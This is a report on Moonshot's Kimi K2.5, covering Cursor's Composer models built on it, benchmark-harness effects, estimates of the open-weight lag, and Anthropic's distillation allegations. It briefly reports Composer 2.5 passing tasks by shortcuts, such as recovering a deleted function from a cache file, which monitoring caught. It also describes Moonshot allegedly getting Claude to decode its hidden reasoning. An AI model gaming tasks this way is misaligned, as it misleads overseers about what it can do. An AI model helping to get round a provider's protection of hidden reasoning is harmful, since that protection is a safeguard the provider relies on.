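On 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor from its official account and said that Cursor used K2.5 through the host Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Moonshot can offer a customer different terms from those in the public licence, but it didn't say whether this agreement removed the display requirement or whether Moonshot received any money from it.

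### Why Cursor chose K2.5

Cursor's research team explains its choice in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Before training, it compared several open-weight models, including K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on three internal tests:

| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State tracking (lower is better) | Prediction error on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
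| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

FreshBench tests knowledge of programming facts that earlier Composer models had to look up. In the state-tracking test, a model reads a long series of edits and reproduces the resulting file. The score is the average distance, in characters, between its output and the correct text. The last test measures how well a model predicts Cursor's private code, which no outside developer could have trained on.

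K2.5 came first on one of the three tests, and DeepSeek V3.2 came first on the other two. Cursor chose K2.5 because it had strong overall results and ran efficiently on the company's systems. The choice shows that K2.5 was a good base for Cursor, but not that it was clearly the best one available.

Cursor chose K2.5 mostly for its knowledge of code and its efficient design. It ignored scores on agent benchmarks because its own reinforcement learning would change the model's abilities as an agent anyway, so Moonshot's work on agents, including the swarm, had little influence on the choice. Cursor also did not need K2.5's other main addition to K2, the ability to process images. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists text as the only input for the next version, Composer 2.5.

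### What Cursor added

Cursor first continued K2.5's pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code. It used most of the computation on sequences of about 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 256,000 and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. To check that the extra pretraining was worthwhile, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, followed by identical reinforcement learning. Versions that predicted code better after pretraining received more reward during reinforcement learning.

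Cursor ran the reinforcement learning in a simulation of its own editor. Composer 2 worked on coding tasks with the finished product's tools, such as file editing, code search and a command line. It made several attempts at each task, and training favoured the better ones. The reward also covered coding style and communication. Cursor sometimes had to add penalties during training, for example when the model began writing long passages of reasoning in its code comments.

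A further penalty discouraged unnecessary work:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, an effort of 3 adds a penalty of 2 points and an effort of 15 adds 6, so five times the effort triples the penalty. Extra steps therefore raise the penalty most on easy tasks, and the model can still work for a long time on hard ones. Moonshot had pursued the same aim with Toggle, which switches a fixed budget on and off.

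Composer 2 also learned to summarise its own history when the context window fills up. Each summary is about 1,000 tokens long, according to VentureBeat. Cursor applies the final reward to the summaries as well as to the code, so training discourages summaries that leave out something the model needs later. In Cursor's experiments, summaries trained this way led to fewer errors than summaries written on instruction, and used far fewer tokens. Like the swarm, the method lets a model handle more material than fits in its window, but with only one agent.

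Fireworks generated the model's attempts on chips in the United States and Europe. After every training step, Cursor sent Fireworks the changes to the weights, usually a few gigabytes. The generation and training software can route the same token to different experts, so Cursor's system recorded the experts used in each attempt and reused them in training. Moonshot had handled similar mismatches by excluding the affected tokens.

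Cursor needed the weights to do all this. It changed every part of the model, but it didn't need Moonshot's training data or code because it supplied its own.

### A quarter of the compute

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Pretraining K2 and K2.5 took about 6 × 10^24 operations, by the estimate given earlier. If Robinson's quarter refers to that total, Cursor added about 18 × 10^24 operations.

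That would be a very large run for the time available. K2.5 was released 49 days before 17 March, which is probably the date in the internal name. At an assumed 1.5 quadrillion operations per second per chip, Cursor would have needed at least 2,800 chips running continuously, which is feasible for a company of its size. But Robinson's figure is hard to check, because Cursor hasn't said whether it includes the computation used to generate the model's attempts at tasks, which can be a large part of reinforcement learning.

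Cursor's reinforcement learning could reward good solutions only because the base model could already program, so the base model's quarter of the computation doesn't mean it contributed a quarter of the ability.

### How much the scores rose

K2.5 scored 50.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Moonshot's test, and Composer 2 scored 61.7 in Cursor's. The gain of 10.9 points mixes a change of model with a change of harness. Moonshot used the benchmark's standard harness with thinking turned off. Cursor used its own agent, added instructions about where to put files, and averaged five runs. Cursor also tested K2.5 in its own harness:

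| Test | K2.5, Moonshot's score | K2.5, Cursor's harness | Composer 2, Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| CursorBench | – | 36.0 | 61.3 |

In the same harness, Composer 2 scores 14.4 points higher than K2.5 on Terminal-Bench. Composer 2 used Cursor's tools throughout its training and K2.5 had not used them before, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the tools rather than better programming.

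The harness matters even more on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2 beat K2.5 by 8.6 points when both ran in Cursor's harness, but by only 0.7 points when compared with the K2.5 score that Moonshot reported. Cursor told the models little more than to solve the problem, whereas Moonshot had written prompts specially for these tests. K2.5's published score seems to have depended more on the setup than those of GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower in Cursor's harness than in its published results, compared with drops of 6.4 for GLM-5 and 2.4 for Claude Opus 4.5.

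CursorBench uses tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers. In one, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts, although the second and third succeeded. The model has to compare the code with the program's logs, which contain misleading warnings, and trace the fault to a bug in a build tool. The typical CursorBench request is 390 characters long and leads to 181 changed lines. On the public SWE-bench tests, the typical description is at least 1,185 characters long and the fix changes no more than ten lines.

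K2.5's 36.0 was the lowest score that Cursor reported on this test, well below GPT-5.2 at 56.5 and Opus 4.5 at 48.4. The first Composer scored higher, at 38.0, although K2.5 beat it by more than 7 points on both public tests. This reversal suggests that K2.5 was better at clearly described problems than at brief, vague requests that need large changes. But Cursor had also trained the first Composer for its own editor, and the tasks are private, so outsiders can't separate the two explanations.

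During Cursor's reinforcement learning, the model's average score rose, and so did the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. If the model had only learned to repeat its best existing solutions more reliably, that chance would have stayed about the same.

### Composer 2.5

Cursor kept K2.5 as the base for Composer 2.5, which it released on 18 May, four weeks after Moonshot replaced K2.5 with K2.6. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the new version started from the same checkpoint as Composer 2 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. For some of these tasks, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild the feature and pass the original tests.

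The model sometimes completed tasks without doing the intended work. In one case, it recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. Cursor caught such cases with monitoring tools, but these shortcuts show that success on a synthetic task can overstate what a model has learned.

Composer 2.5 still made large gains over Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer* product page shows the Terminal-Bench 2.0 score rising from 61.7 to 69.3 per cent and the SWE-bench Multilingual score from 73.7 to 79.8 per cent. Artificial Analysis gave Composer 2.5 in Cursor's harness 63 points on its Coding Agent Index, behind Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65, each in its developer's own harness. Tasks cost an average of $0.44 with Composer's fast mode and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

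These results are the best evidence for the value of K2.5's open weights. When Moonshot released the model in January, it was behind the leading closed models at programming, and further training brought it close to their successors within four months. Cursor says its own training accounted for 85 per cent of the computation behind Composer 2.5, and few companies could afford a run on that scale.

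Composer's list price is slightly lower than Moonshot's was for K2.5: 50 cents per million input tokens and 2.50 dollars per million output tokens, compared with 60 cents and 3 dollars. Cached input costs twice as much, however, at 20 cents per million. The 75-step task described earlier would cost

5.55 × $0.20 + 0.15 × $0.50 + 0.075 × $2.50 = $1.37

with Composer 2.5, compared with 87 cents for K2.5 on Moonshot's API. Composer would be cheaper only if it finished the job in fewer steps.

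Composer's reliance on K2.5 may soon end. SpaceX bought Cursor in August, and in November Cursor's parent company told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, in July (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Cursor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The Grok Build product page still offers Composer 2.5 and names K2.5 as its base, so programmers are using a descendant of K2.5 three months after Moonshot switched off the original.

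### Other measures of use

Other American companies have built on Moonshot's models. Thinking Machines Lab used K2.5 in making Inkling, which it released in July. Since then, developers have tended to choose K3, as with Harvey's legal model, Tenet. K2.5 seems to have appealed to developers as a base partly because it was new. A company that has already trained its own version has more reason to keep an old base, as Cursor did.

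Public counts of use are harder to interpret than a case like Composer. Hugging Face downloads measure interest in the files but not how much they are used, since a host may download K2.5 once and serve thousands of customers, and a researcher may download it several times and never use it for real work. The number of derived models is also a weak measure, because many are copies in another format or at a lower precision, and each copy counts as much as Composer would have if Cursor had published its weights.

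OpenRouter counts the tokens that its customers send and receive, which is closer to actual use. But this count favours wordy models. K2.5 tended to write longer answers than Gemini 3 Pro, so it would look more popular even if customers asked both the same number of questions. Low prices and free trials also attract traffic, and large companies often buy directly from a host, so OpenRouter doesn't count their tokens.

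The 13 companies that once offered K2.5 through an API must have expected some demand, since each had to set aside expensive chips for it. The number of providers is weak evidence of quality, though, because the licence let them offer the model without paying Moonshot.

Moonshot's revenue is a more direct sign of demand for its products. Estimates of its annualised revenue in April 2026 range from 200 to 300 million dollars. K2.5 was the company's newest model for most of that spring, but the total also includes Kimi app subscriptions and use of older models. If WhyOps's estimate is right, Cursor was earning at least six times as much as Moonshot, although much of Cursor's revenue came from selling access to other companies' models.

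In October 2025, Moonshot was reportedly close to raising money at a valuation of $3.8 billion. By the end of July 2026, its valuation was $35 billion, about nine times as high. K2.5 alone could not explain this increase. Moonshot also released K2 Thinking, K2.6 and K3 during that period, and K3 came out two weeks before the July round closed. A valuation also reflects what investors expect from future models, so it is weak evidence about the quality of any one release.

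Moonshot has since changed how it earns money from open weights. Under K3's licence, a host that earns more than $20 million a year selling access to the model must sign an agreement with Moonshot, which can take up to 30 per cent of the revenue.

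## Chinese model releases of January 2026 and the gap to US models

Moonshot released K2.5 during a run of Chinese launches that began just before Christmas 2025 and lasted until the Lunar New Year on 17 February 2026. The table lists the main ones. The dates for GLM-4.7, K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 match those in Epoch AI's model database.

| Released | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Input | Weights published |
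|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December | GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 355 billion | Text | Yes |
| 23 December | MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax | 230 billion | Text | Yes |
| 22 January | ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | 2.4 trillion | Text, images, audio, video | No |
| 26 January | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Alibaba | Over 1 trillion | Text | No |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 1 trillion | Text, images, video | Yes |
| 27 January | DeepSeek-OCR 2 | DeepSeek | 3 billion | Images of documents | Yes |
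| 2 February | Step 3.5 Flash | StepFun | 196 billion | Text | Yes |
| 11 February | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | Text | Yes |
| 12 February | MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | 230 billion | Text | Yes |
| 16 February | Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 397 billion | Text, images, video | Yes |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 were not open-weight, although both companies had published the weights of earlier models. DeepSeek's January release was a small model for reading documents, and its main model was still V3.2, from 1 December.

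### Why so many came at once

The holiday is one likely reason, because much of China stops work for a week or more and people have time to try a new app. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had drawn attention around the world after a well-timed launch in January 2025, shortly before that year's holiday.

Many people expected DeepSeek to release V4 early in 2026, which gave its rivals a reason to launch first. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, still called V4 "long-rumored" in late February, and DeepSeek didn't release it until 24 April. Z.ai and MiniMax also had new shareholders to impress, since both had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January, while Moonshot was still privately owned.

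Moonshot's usual pace explains K2.5's date at least as well. The model came out 82 days after K2 Thinking and 83 days before K2.6. Z.ai took 51 days to get from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 and another 55 to reach GLM-5.1. When several companies each release a model every two or three months, some launches will fall close together, and close to a holiday or an anniversary, by chance.

### How long K2.5 stood out

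K2.5 was the first leading open-weight model to accept images, according to Artificial Analysis. The other strong open-weight models at the time, including DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax M2.1, accepted only text. Before K2.5, a company that wanted to run its own model on scanned invoices had to use a weaker model or add a second one to read the images. Qwen3.5, released 20 days after K2.5, also had open weights and accepted images, but K2.5 remained the top open-weight model on Arena's vision leaderboard into March.

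The swarm was harder to copy, but Moonshot did not release its harness, so the swarm set the Kimi app apart more than it did the downloadable model.

K2.5's lead in overall ability lasted two to ten weeks, depending on the measure. GLM-5, released 15 days after K2.5, beat it in the SWE-bench team's February ranking and tied with it on Arena. But K2.5 scores 148.2 to GLM-5's 146.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. GLM-5.1 passed K2.5 on that index on 7 April with 149.9. These margins are small compared with Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.5, which is 145.1 to 154.6.

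### Turning scores into months

A gap in points is hard to interpret, so several researchers convert it into time by measuring how long ago a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. The result depends on the benchmarks, what counts as "reaching" a score, and the date of the measurement.

Epoch AI made this calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To test for significance, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the ECI each time. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months when Epoch AI applied the same method to January 2023 to October 2025.

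Under the 5 per cent rule, an open-weight model can count as having caught up while its score is still lower than the closed model's. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Epoch's published scores allow a rough version of the strict calculation for individual models. The table pairs each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that scored higher. An even earlier closed model may also have scored higher, so each lag is a minimum.

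| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | Closed model already ahead | Its ECI | Lag, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 | o3 (16 April 2025) | 147.3 | 204 days |
| K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 150.0 | 173 days |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 146.6 | o3 (16 April 2025) | 147.3 | 301 days |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 150.0 | 243 days |
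| K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 153.5 | 153 days |

K2.5 was therefore nearly six months behind on this measure, and K2.6 at least five. The strict rule can be unstable. GLM-5.1 missed GPT-5's score by 0.06 points, so its lag is counted from August 2025. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have been counted from a later model. Epoch's resampling avoids such jumps.

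Measured in points, Moonshot's gap to the closed models was about the same at both releases. K2.5 came out 6.0 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro, and K2.6 came out 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. The gap widens between open-weight releases. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Pro three days after K2.6, which increased the gap to 7.8 points. Epoch's average gap for the five months was 8 points.

Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. The leading American companies also don't always release their best models, and the comparison leaves out unreleased models.

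### Other estimates

Artificial Analysis usually reports the gap in points on its Intelligence Index. K2.5 was 4 points behind GPT-5.2 in January. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro 6 points behind GPT-5.5. An Artificial Analysis speaker said in a talk, summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, that open-weight models had trailed by roughly three to nine months since mid-2023. The talk compared K2.6 to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, released 147 and 130 days earlier, respectively.

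yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies one version of the Intelligence Index to models of every date and finds the first closed model with at least the same score. By this method, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June. K2.5's lag would be at least 70 days, because Gemini 3 Pro, which came out that much earlier, scored one point higher on the version used in January.

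Lambert distrusts the narrow gaps on this index, partly because it averages many tests. Interconnects suggests that the index was "a bit unrepresentative of the true frontier", not that open-weight models had come closer than ever.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent estimate of the gap. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index to compare models over time. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. This puts models from different years on one scale even if they were evaluated on different tests.

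Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days from the release of the first closed model that matched its score to the release of its weights. Moonshot's K3 was 95 days behind by this count, and K3.1 Pro was 64. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models with 337 points, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Its lag had grown to 93 days, but only because 29 days had passed since its weights came out. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its API 12 days before publishing the weights, when the model was 52 days behind.

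Moonshot's recent models therefore seem closer to the frontier than K2.5 was. But the estimates use different indices and rules, so the drop from 173 days to 64 overstates the change. On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024. The lag has varied from release to release, with no steady trend.

It also varies by skill. In hacking, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and in a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly they were about seven months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that a model can complete, using data from the evaluation group METR. For closed models, that length has doubled about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle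 tasks

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. If the best open-weight model can do a job that takes a person seven hours, the best closed model can do one that takes about twelve.

K2.5 got close to GPT-5 with much less computation. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5's training is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about eleven times its estimate for K2.5. Training methods improve quickly, and K2.5 came out almost six months later, which could account for some of the difference. Anthropic has offered another explanation.

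### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026, four weeks after K2.5's release, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Companies often distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from distilling Claude to build a competitor, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, compared with over 13 million to MiniMax and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot allegedly used hundreds of fraudulent accounts, averaging more than 3,000 exchanges each. The requests focused on tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and images. Anthropic says Moonshot later tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers.

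Anthropic says it linked the accounts to Moonshot through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. That would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic published neither the metadata nor any of the exchanges. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion because it competes with Moonshot and supports American limits on chip exports. It used the accusation to argue for those limits.

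Anthropic's post does not tie the campaign to K2.5. It names no Kimi version and gives no dates for Moonshot's activity. Anthropic was more specific about MiniMax, saying it detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. The targets of Moonshot's campaign fit K2.5, which added image input to K2 and improved on its computer use and agent work, but they would fit K2.6 equally well.

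Moonshot's account doesn't settle the question either. The company names only in-house models as the source of K2.5's fine-tuning examples, which conflicts with the accusation if it means that Claude's answers were among those examples. But Anthropic notes that a company can also use exchanges with Claude to create reinforcement learning tasks, and Moonshot hasn't said where all of K2.5's tasks came from.

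### How much distillation could have helped

Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would put Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges at 34 to 85 billion tokens. That is less than 0.6 per cent of the 15 trillion tokens in K2.5's joint pretraining, but two to four times the 20 billion that Olmo 3 used for supervised fine-tuning. Claude's answers could therefore have made a real difference to fine-tuning.

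Interconnects nevertheless doubts that distillation was a crucial factor. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, and finding out which answers help is itself a research problem. In reinforcement learning, a model also has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computation, so Moonshot would have had to do that part itself.

K2.5's wins over Claude Opus 4.5 on some benchmarks don't disprove the accusation. Lambert points out that a model trained on another model's outputs can outperform it, and believes that a Claude Sonnet model once did so after Anthropic trained it on outputs from the larger Opus.

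Other critics questioned Anthropic's standing to complain. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation alongside Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its own training data. Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, argued that the three companies were all short of good data because they were independent and had no large parent company to supply it. But in September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, which fits that explanation poorly.

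None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. The dispute resumed in July with K3, when White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no public evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

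According to Deutsche Welle's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制*, China's commerce ministry called the American charges baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines Lab, for example, used text generated by K2.5 to begin fine-tuning Inkling. Unlike the conduct that Anthropic alleges, this was allowed under K2.5's licence.

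### Claude's answers under Kimi's name

Anthropic made a more serious claim in September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot. It says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved part of the traffic for training. The company allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period.

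The report also describes how Moonshot allegedly obtained Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's API returns a coded reference to the reasoning instead of the full text. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

K2.5 can't have been trained on these exchanges, because Moonshot published its weights in January. But if Anthropic's claim is true, someone who tested K2.5 through Moonshot's API that summer may have received some answers from Claude. Moonshot served K2.5 until the end of August, and Anthropic doesn't say which Kimi models the customers had asked for. The benchmark results from January and February predate the period Anthropic describes, and anyone who runs the downloaded weights can be sure the answers come from K2.5.
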